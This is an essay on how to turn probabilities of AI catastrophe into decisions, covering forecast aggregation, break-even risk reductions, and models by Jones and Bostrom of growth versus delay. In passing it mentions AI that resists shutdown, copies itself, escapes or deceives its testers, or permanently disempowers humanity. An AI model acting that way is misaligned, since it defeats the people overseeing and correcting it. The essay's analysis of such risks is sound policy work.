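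This saving is called the value of information. A test has this value only if its result could change a decision, so even an accurate test can be worthless. Here, stopping is better whenever the risk is above 1%. Suppose a test wrongly raises the alarm for one safe course in ten and misses one fatal course in ten. A clean result lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.6%, so the developers can carry on, and the test saves 3.6 units on average. If the test instead misses one fatal course in five, a clean result leaves a risk of about 1.2%. The developers should then stop whatever the result, so they have no reason to run the test.

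Chapman, in *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, makes a similar point with gambling machines that take a dollar and return either two dollars or nothing. A brown box pays out 45% of the time. Of two identical-looking green boxes, one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does, so a green box picked at random also has a 45% chance of paying out on the first coin. Suppose a player has two dollars and puts in the second only if the first pays. With the brown box, the player ends up with $1.86 on average and would do better not to play. With a green box, the average is $2.26, because the result of the first coin helps to show which green box it is.

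Commenters objected that ordinary expected value handles this if the player compares whole strategies, including what to do after each result. Chapman agreed, but replied that calculating a strategy's value requires knowing more than the 45%. Both are right, so someone told only "45%" can't apply expected value here, even though the theory itself is sound.

Nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, so useful evidence about AI risk has to come from something safer, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown. Such tests are far from perfect, and the short-term questions that sceptics and worried experts tried in their joint project seemed likely to resolve little of their disagreement. But even a small shift in a probability estimate can be valuable to a decision maker whose estimate is close to the point where the best choice changes.

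### Forecasts that depend on the response

A forecast of catastrophe is partly a forecast of what people will do about the danger. Suppose the risk is 1% if governments act and 9% if they do not, and both responses are equally likely. The overall forecast is then 5%, although neither response leads to a 5% risk.

A government deciding whether to act needs the two separate figures. If catastrophe costs 1,000 and acting costs 10, the expected cost is 20 with action (10 plus 1% of 1,000) and 90 without it (9% of 1,000). An official who took 5% as the risk of doing nothing would put that cost at only 50. An official who thought the 5% applied either way would see no benefit in acting.

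The average can become false if governments are reassured by it. If they see 5%, decide the danger is tolerable and don't act, the risk becomes 9%. In some cases no single published number can be right. Suppose governments act if the published forecast is at least 5% and otherwise do nothing. Then any forecast of 5% or more leads to a risk of 1%, and any lower forecast leads to a risk of 9%. The statement "1% if governments act and 9% if they don't" is correct either way.

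The expert panel that gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 also gave even odds of government restrictions on an AI release by then. Anyone who cites the 0.3% as a reason not to restrict AI may be relying on a number that already assumes some chance of restrictions. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is conditional on full-speed development, so it overstates the risk for someone who expects a slowdown. But it is close to what a government needs when deciding whether to slow development.

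Even a pair of conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments may act only when things already look bad. Suppose action would cut the risk from 20% to 10% in an alarming situation and from 1% to 0.5% in a calm one. If governments act only when alarmed, a good forecaster will say that the risk is 10% if they act and 1% if they don't. Action then seems to make the risk ten times higher, even though it halves the risk in both situations. The forecaster has to estimate instead what the risk would be if governments acted in the situation they are actually in.

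### Combining several people's forecasts

So far, the weights on the possible probabilities have been one person's. A decision maker who consults several forecasters has to choose how to combine their answers, and common methods can give very different results. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 10%. The second column of the table shows the results if the lowest forecast falls to one in 100 million.

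| Method | Forecasts of 0.01%, 0.5% and 10% | With the lowest at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.38% | 0.018% |

To find the geometric mean of odds for n forecasts, one turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. In the earlier example, where stopping made sense above a 1% risk, the developers would stop if they used the mean and carry on if they used either of the other methods.

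*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of forecasters' probabilities. If only one forecaster is right, the others add no information, and nobody knows who is right, the mean is the average over who might be right. The mean also suits decisions, because expected value depends on probabilities and not on their logarithms. It also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each event one third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total below 100%.

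A commenter on the essay used a lottery to illustrate a weakness of the mean. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in 10. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person should be trusted. Nine people roughly calculate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence and get one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in 10. The numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't decide what to do without knowing how people reached them.

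A few wild answers barely change a median, which is useful when some forecasters may have misread the question or typed the wrong number. But the median also doesn't reflect how high the high answers are. If the 10% in the table were 90%, the median would still be 0.5%. Howard's objection to the median applies if a decision maker thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, but not if they think the highest forecasts are mostly mistakes and so should get less weight. This matters for AI because the best-known surveys usually report medians, and in the survey of AI researchers that Kauk used, the mean was more than three times the median.

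The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight in both directions, which makes sense if people give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different, random times. Experts who stop later tend to give more extreme forecasts, and in this model averaging log odds beats averaging probabilities. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Part of this advantage may come from past forecasters having been too cautious, since the method gives more extreme answers than the mean. It is hard to know whether the same would be true for extinction, where a forecaster can give one in 100 million without any risk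 of embarrassment.

Another attraction of the method is that forecasts can be combined before or after updating on new evidence with the same result, as long as the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. For forecasts of 10% and 1%, evidence that multiplies the odds by ten leads to 25% in either order. With the mean, combining first gives 37% and combining last gives 31%. Supporters of the mean can answer that the order should matter, because evidence that one forecaster expected and the other did not is also a reason to trust the first forecaster more.

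Sometimes no average of experts' probabilities is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, which together makes nine to one, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and see the same models, so their evidence is far from independent, but anyone combining their forecasts still needs to know what evidence each one adds.

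### An attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

Bates (2022) focuses on which average to use in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when a disaster requires several uncertain steps. If someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%. The contest's organizers had estimated 15%.

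Bates adapted a six-step model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and asked 42 people for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. They were recruited through online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
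| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates needed the third step to exclude catastrophes that people order, because the question was about AI that escapes control.

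Bates went beyond the 18.7% figure by using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%, and the 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds.

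Many results are low because a high answer can't offset a low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 1% cuts the product to 0.08%, while changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%.

This is correct as a description of the results, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to use in a decision. Suppose one urn has 1 red ball in 100 and another has 49. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball, and win $80 if it is red or lose $20 if it isn't. The chance of red is 25%, and the bet gains an average of $5. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance at 9% and would have you refuse. Bates's own results show the same problem. In 7.6% of the simulations the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone contribute

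0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7%

to the total, which is already more than 1.6%. Someone who accepted the simulated results as their own beliefs would have to use 9.65%.

The simulated results may also be unreliable because the method picks each step's answer separately, which assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 20%. Their totals are 53% and 0.006%, with a mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean of the results is only 2.8%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.6%. Most of the fall from 27% to 0.6% comes from mixing their answers rather than from the choice of average.

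Bates called this the strongest objection to the method, and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. Without mixing, the mean was about 17% rather than 9.65%, and the geometric mean of odds was about 2.3% rather than 1.6%. So mixing roughly halves the mean in the survey, and the choice of average accounts for most of the remaining fall. The result also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

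A six-step model may favour low estimates because it assumes catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. If there are several routes to losing control, or several AGIs that people must contain one after another, a low probability for one of them lowers the total probability much less.

Bates's advice for organizations that fund safety work is stronger than the 1.6% estimate. A plan suited to the average risk may be wrong both for a world where AI is nearly safe and for one where it is very dangerous, so it is worth paying to find out which world we are in. Bates suggests studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, since the answers to that question best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones.

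Bates does not treat 1.6% as negligible either, comparing it to a 1.6% chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, which would make most people think hard. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe costs 1,000 and stopping costs 10, a 1.6% risk has an expected cost of 16, so the developers should still stop.

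## What does an expected-value calculation recommend?

The developers in the earlier example could remove all the risk by stopping, but most real precautions remove only part of it. A licensing rule or a research programme might lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, and someone has to decide whether that reduction justifies the rule or programme.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and Δ (delta) the amount by which it lowers the probability. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Taking the precaution costs C and leaves an expected loss of (p − Δ)L, so it pays if

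C + (p − Δ)L < pL

which simplifies to

Δ > C/L

The ratio C/L is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability that would justify the cost. As in Gowers's calculation, this ratio does not depend on the starting risk p, although no precaution can reduce the risk by more than p.

Suppose a precaution costs 1% of world output for one year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so C is $1.2 trillion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and each of the 8.2 billion people now alive counts for $1 million, L is $8.2 quadrillion. The break-even risk reduction is

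1,200,000,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00015

or about 0.015 percentage points. At Hubinger's 10%, the precaution would have to remove only about one part in 700 of the risk. But AIRO's forecast for the twelve months from September 2026 was 0.01%, so for someone who accepts that figure, even removing the whole of that year's risk would not justify the cost.

The next table changes the inputs one at a time and then together.

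| Change to the example | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.015 |
| Each life counts for $10 million | 0.0015 |
| Each life counts for $100,000 | 0.15 |
| The precaution costs 1% of output every year for ten years | 0.15 |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 0.15 |
| The last three changes together | 15 |

Each change has a tenfold effect, and the effects multiply. A cut of 0.015 percentage points is easy to imagine, but a cut of 15 would exceed the total risk in most published estimates.

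### The price of a life

The $1 million is a value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers can ask people what they would pay, or observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

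People in poorer countries have less money to spend on reducing their risk of death. World output per person is about a sixth of the American figure, so scaling an American value of $10 million per life by income gives about $1.7 million, and $1 million is a fairly cautious world average. Scaling by income gives a life in a rich country a higher value than one in a poor country, which many people find objectionable. A government spending its own citizens' money can avoid this problem by using one value for all of them.

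The figure also works only for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death probably can't pay $1.18 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance. The figure still works for a precaution that cuts the risk by a fraction of a percentage point, but the total loss L is a convenient number for calculation, not a sum that anyone would or could pay.

### Spending on safety

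*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected or threatened, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output, and it would be worth paying up to that amount for a measure that removed the whole 1% risk.

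To allow for measures that remove less, Jones builds a model in which extra spending lowers the risk by smaller and smaller amounts:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the amount spent, and α sets how effective spending is. The main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones reports that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

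That result fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years uses up about 1.6 years' worth of output. After allowing for the ten years that people will have aged and for discounting, Jones values the rest of a life at about 120 years of output per person, so a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth

0.0033 × 120 ≈ 0.4 years of output

The cost is four times the benefit, apparently because the model includes ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year's cost when comparing it with the lives saved. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents, and optimal spending in the main case is zero. The same model would recommend 15.8% if the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%.

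Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was zero in a third of the runs. These results are also too high because they use the same formula. The problem with the formula doesn't affect the simple argument about the $100,000 or Jones's observation that the case for spending is weakest when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

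Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by comparing total costs with total benefits. They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion, and they claim that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is higher than the usual one, at five billion deaths. They then count only American lives:

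1. If such a catastrophe happens, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it, because the world will have fewer than nine billion people.
2. A cut of 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans, on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

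The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and would still pass if it cut the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the money would go on defence against pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Competent research with that budget could very likely do that if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but not if the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is smaller than the required cut.

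### What faster growth is worth

Some precautions cost little money but slow AI down, and then C has to include whatever good the AI would have done. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In the simplest version, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but also brings a fixed yearly risk of extinction, and society can stop using it at any time. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

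yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, and 10% growth is worth more than that.

As in Aschenbrenner's argument, people have more to lose as they get richer, so at some point they should stop taking the risk. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can't rise above a ceiling. On Jones's figures, an average American's well-being is already at six sevenths of that ceiling.

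With a 1% yearly risk and γ equal to 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died along the way. With γ equal to 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

A second version replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when the AI is adopted. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, incomes would grow by 2% a year.

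| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because people are already close to the ceiling. Longer life can justify more risk. Halving a death rate of 1% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which gives people a good reason to accept some risk of dying sooner. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

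The model leaves out some options that would favour caution. For example, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends it to allow for growth from sources other than deploying AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's cutoffs also apply only to a choice between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. If a few years of research could halve the danger, it might be better to wait even if the current risk were 4% and below the cutoff.

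### What a delay costs

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. If the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years with it, launching it increases life expectancy as long as

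(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below about 97%. The 1,400 years come from assuming that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so the price of a delay is more useful. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives if AI would have ended all deaths. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion. The break-even risk reduction for one year of delay is therefore

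62,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.75 percentage points. A one-year delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% is worth its price on this reckoning, and one that lowers it from 10% to 9.5% is not.

The bar is lower if the risk is already high. If the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, then in expectation half of the people who would die because of a delay would have died anyway, and the bar falls to about 0.38 points.

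It also depends on how much life AI would add. Suppose people have R years left on average without AI, and AI would give each of them G more. Anyone who dies during the delay loses G years, while extinction costs each person R + G years. With 0.75% of people dying each year, the break-even reduction is

0.75% × G/(R + G)

If R is 40 and AI adds 20 years, the bar is 0.25 percentage points. If it adds five years, the bar is 0.08 points, and if AI does nothing for health, this cost of delay disappears. Uncertainty about the benefits matters less than one might expect. With only a one in ten chance of 1,360 extra years and otherwise no gain, the average gain is 136 years and the bar is still nearly 0.6 points. This result assumes, however, that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their next one.

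Bostrom's own timing model gives a higher threshold. When the risk is low, a year's delay must reduce it by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. That gives the right average lifetime, but most deaths come in old age, and only about one person in 130 actually dies each year. The model therefore overstates the harm of short delays by a factor of about three.

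Using the real death rate can change Bostrom's advice a lot. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, Bostrom recommends waiting eight months. With the real death rate, the same formula gives about 11 years, or perhaps eight or nine after allowing for the aging of today's population. Bostrom's general point still holds, since people whom AI might have saved die during the wait, but "launch soon" is no longer the usual answer for someone who thinks the risk is 20%.

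In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and fully releasing it. Researchers learn most once they have the actual system to test, so a pause of months or a few years is most valuable then. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take time before fully releasing it. This advice depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment. A company with rivals a few months behind might have little time to pause, and if a system can escape or deceive its testers before release, pausing is dangerous too.

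### Whose lives count

All these calculations leave out people who have not been born. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Other commenters pointed out that living people care about their children and about what happens after they die. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, and would not endorse that view as the whole truth. He added that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

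Bostrom's model implies that old people should generally want an earlier launch than young people, because they have less time to wait. Yet in *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, aged 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His view is consistent with the model, which covers people's interests in their own survival, not everything they value, but it suggests that a government can't infer its citizens' wishes from their life expectancy.

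Counting future people lowers the bar for a delay, because a delay costs them little and extinction costs them everything. Suppose we count future people equal in number to those alive today. The loss from extinction doubles and the bar for a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.38. If we count ten trillion future people, at the low end of Broome's estimate, it falls to

62,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000006

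or 0.0006 percentage points. With stakes that large, even tiny probabilities can decide the matter, as in Pascal's mugging.

Even someone who counts future generations can have a reason not to delay superintelligence forever, because other dangers continue during the delay and a friendly superintelligence might remove them. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. For example, suppose engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of permanently ruining humanity's future this century, as Toby Ord estimates, and superintelligence would end that danger. A year's delay then adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least that much. This is 25 times lower than the 0.75-point threshold. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble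 for humanity, and thought that selfish people would rationally accept more.

How much weight the public gives to future people depends on how the question is asked. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also described a future much better than the present. Shulman and Thornley think governments should count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them, because giving future people full weight could justify enormous sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would throw out a government that imposed them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would still fund $1.65 billion of work annually, such as refuges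 where survivors could rebuild.

### When nobody knows what a precaution will do

The break-even rule requires an estimate of Δ, which is often harder to find than an estimate of the total risk. Hundreds of people have published a probability of AI catastrophe, but far fewer have estimated how much a particular law would lower it. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment that makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

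Several precautions together can also achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. In one of their examples, a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and an early-warning system would halve the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. Either precaution alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

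A precaution might even raise the risk. A pause on AI could pass the work to less careful developers, and Bostrom lists other ways it could increase the risk. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. People might also decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later pause that they need.

Suppose a pause has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is

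0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

That is enough to justify a cost of 1% of world output, since the first example required a cut of at least 0.015 points. At even odds, the expected cut is zero and the pause doesn't justify any cost.

The usual reply is right that, because the bar is low, one need not know the size of the effect precisely, but one still needs a precise estimate of how likely the precaution is to help rather than harm. In the example, someone who is 52% sure that the pause helps should support it and someone who is 51% sure should oppose it, yet hardly anyone can tell those levels of confidence apart. A better reply is to choose precautions that are unlikely to backfire, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, or that people can easily reverse if they do.

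### The optimizer's curse

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to choose one whose value was overestimated. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten proposed safety measures would each cut the risk by exactly 0.1 percentage points. Analysts estimate each effect separately, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the ten will be about 0.25 points on average, two and a half times the true effect. If the break-even reduction is 0.15 points, none of the measures is worth its cost, but there is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to be.

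The optimizer's curse is worse when estimates are rough and there are many options. Both conditions apply to efforts to reduce AI risk, where a funder might compare dozens of proposals with little evidence about any of them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such estimates literally. They should start from what similar projects usually achieve and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability warrants. If the starting belief and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

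m + (e − m) × s²/(s² + t²)

where m is the average effect of similar projects, s is the standard deviation of their effects, e is the new estimate and t is the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose the effects of a certain kind of measure average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how much three estimates shrink.

| Estimated cut in risk | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
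|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.019 points |
| 5 points | 5 points | 0.002 points |

The most impressive claim has the smallest adjusted value because it is too unreliable to justify more than a tiny change from the starting belief. The first two measures meet a threshold of 0.015 points, but the third does not.

Karnofsky's method can correct for the optimizer's curse, but the result depends on the starting belief. If that belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, an effect of 5 points is practically impossible. If a few measures have very large effects, as a treaty that ended a dangerous race might, the starting belief should allow for them, and large estimates should shrink much less. Nobody has a record of past measures against AI takeover that would show which curve is right.

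The correction also has to apply to the estimated benefits of AI. An estimate that AI will give people 1,400 years of life is at least as speculative as an estimate that a research programme will cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Shrinking only the benefits of caution would bias the calculation against caution.

### Small changes that reverse the verdict

The growth calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* recommends 40 years of AI when the yearly risk is 1% and γ is 1. At 2%, it recommends stopping at once, because the risk is then as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up" and that both surely fall within our range of uncertainty.

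Bostrom's tables contain similar reversals. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the advice is to launch as soon as possible. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the advice becomes never to launch. If they also expect life with superintelligence to be twice as good, the advice is again to launch as soon as possible.

One answer is that someone who doesn't know which input is right should average over the possibilities, as they would with any other uncertainty, instead of choosing between the two extreme verdicts. Under Jones's model, the best choice for a person who thinks yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely is to use the AI for about seven and a half years. On the model's measure of well-being, that is less than 1% better than not using it at all, while using it for the full 40 years would be about 7% worse than not using it. Averaging can't fix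 a model that leaves out something important, such as the option of making AI safer first, but it does keep the recommendation from depending entirely on one made-up number.

Some recommendations also hold even if the estimates behind them are badly wrong. Even if Shulman and Thornley have overstated the benefit of each unit of risk reduction tenfold, their $10 billion for AI safety and governance would still be worth spending if it cut the risk by 0.015 percentage points. The case for a worldwide delay of several years is far more sensitive to errors, because it depends on how many deaths AI would prevent, how fast safety research progresses, what rivals do in the meantime and whether future people count. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore reasonably disagree about such a delay while both supporting the spending.

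## Can a probability be too small to act on?

Under the break-even rule Δ > C/L, the reduction in risk needed to justify a given cost shrinks towards zero as the loss L grows, with no lower limit. If the loss is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it justifies almost any cost, so a stranger could exploit the rule just by claiming that a large enough loss is at stake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines such a stranger, who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponents. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is already about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the threat has four. The number takes only a few symbols to write, but people can't easily give the story a probability that is correspondingly small.

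A version by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers. The mugger wants Pascal's wallet, whose 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the promise is true at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands over the wallet.

One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. If p(N) is the credence that a mugger will deliver N happy days, the deal is attractive whenever p(N) × N exceeds 1, so p(N) must fall at least as fast as 1/N to make every offer unattractive. This is reasonable for money, since few muggers own a fortune. Yudkowsky considers a general rule against hypotheses that require an enormous universe, but worries that it would also favour the theory that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

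Some commenters thought that paying was as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a tiny imbalance is enough to favor paying. Yudkowsky left the problem open, saying he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

### Fifty thousand good trades

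The difficulty arises even without muggers or expected-value reasoning. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

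| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 6,904 | 1 followed by 6,904 zeros | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. The argument has three steps:

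1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. So the last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value risky prospects has one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory accepts step 3, which means giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A *timid* theory rejects step 1, so at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of success. The third kind of theory rejects step 2, which philosophers call transitivity. Someone who follows such a theory prefers each ticket to the one before but also prefers the first to the last, so they would pay to go back to the first ticket and then begin the same trades again.

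Expected-value reasoning is reckless if value has no upper limit. However small the probability p of winning a prize, the gamble has a higher expected value than a certain good if the prize is worth more than 1/p times as much.

### The case for fanaticism

Other philosophers call recklessness fanaticism, and a few defend it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the person, but finds the theories that support this intuition harder to believe than fanaticism.

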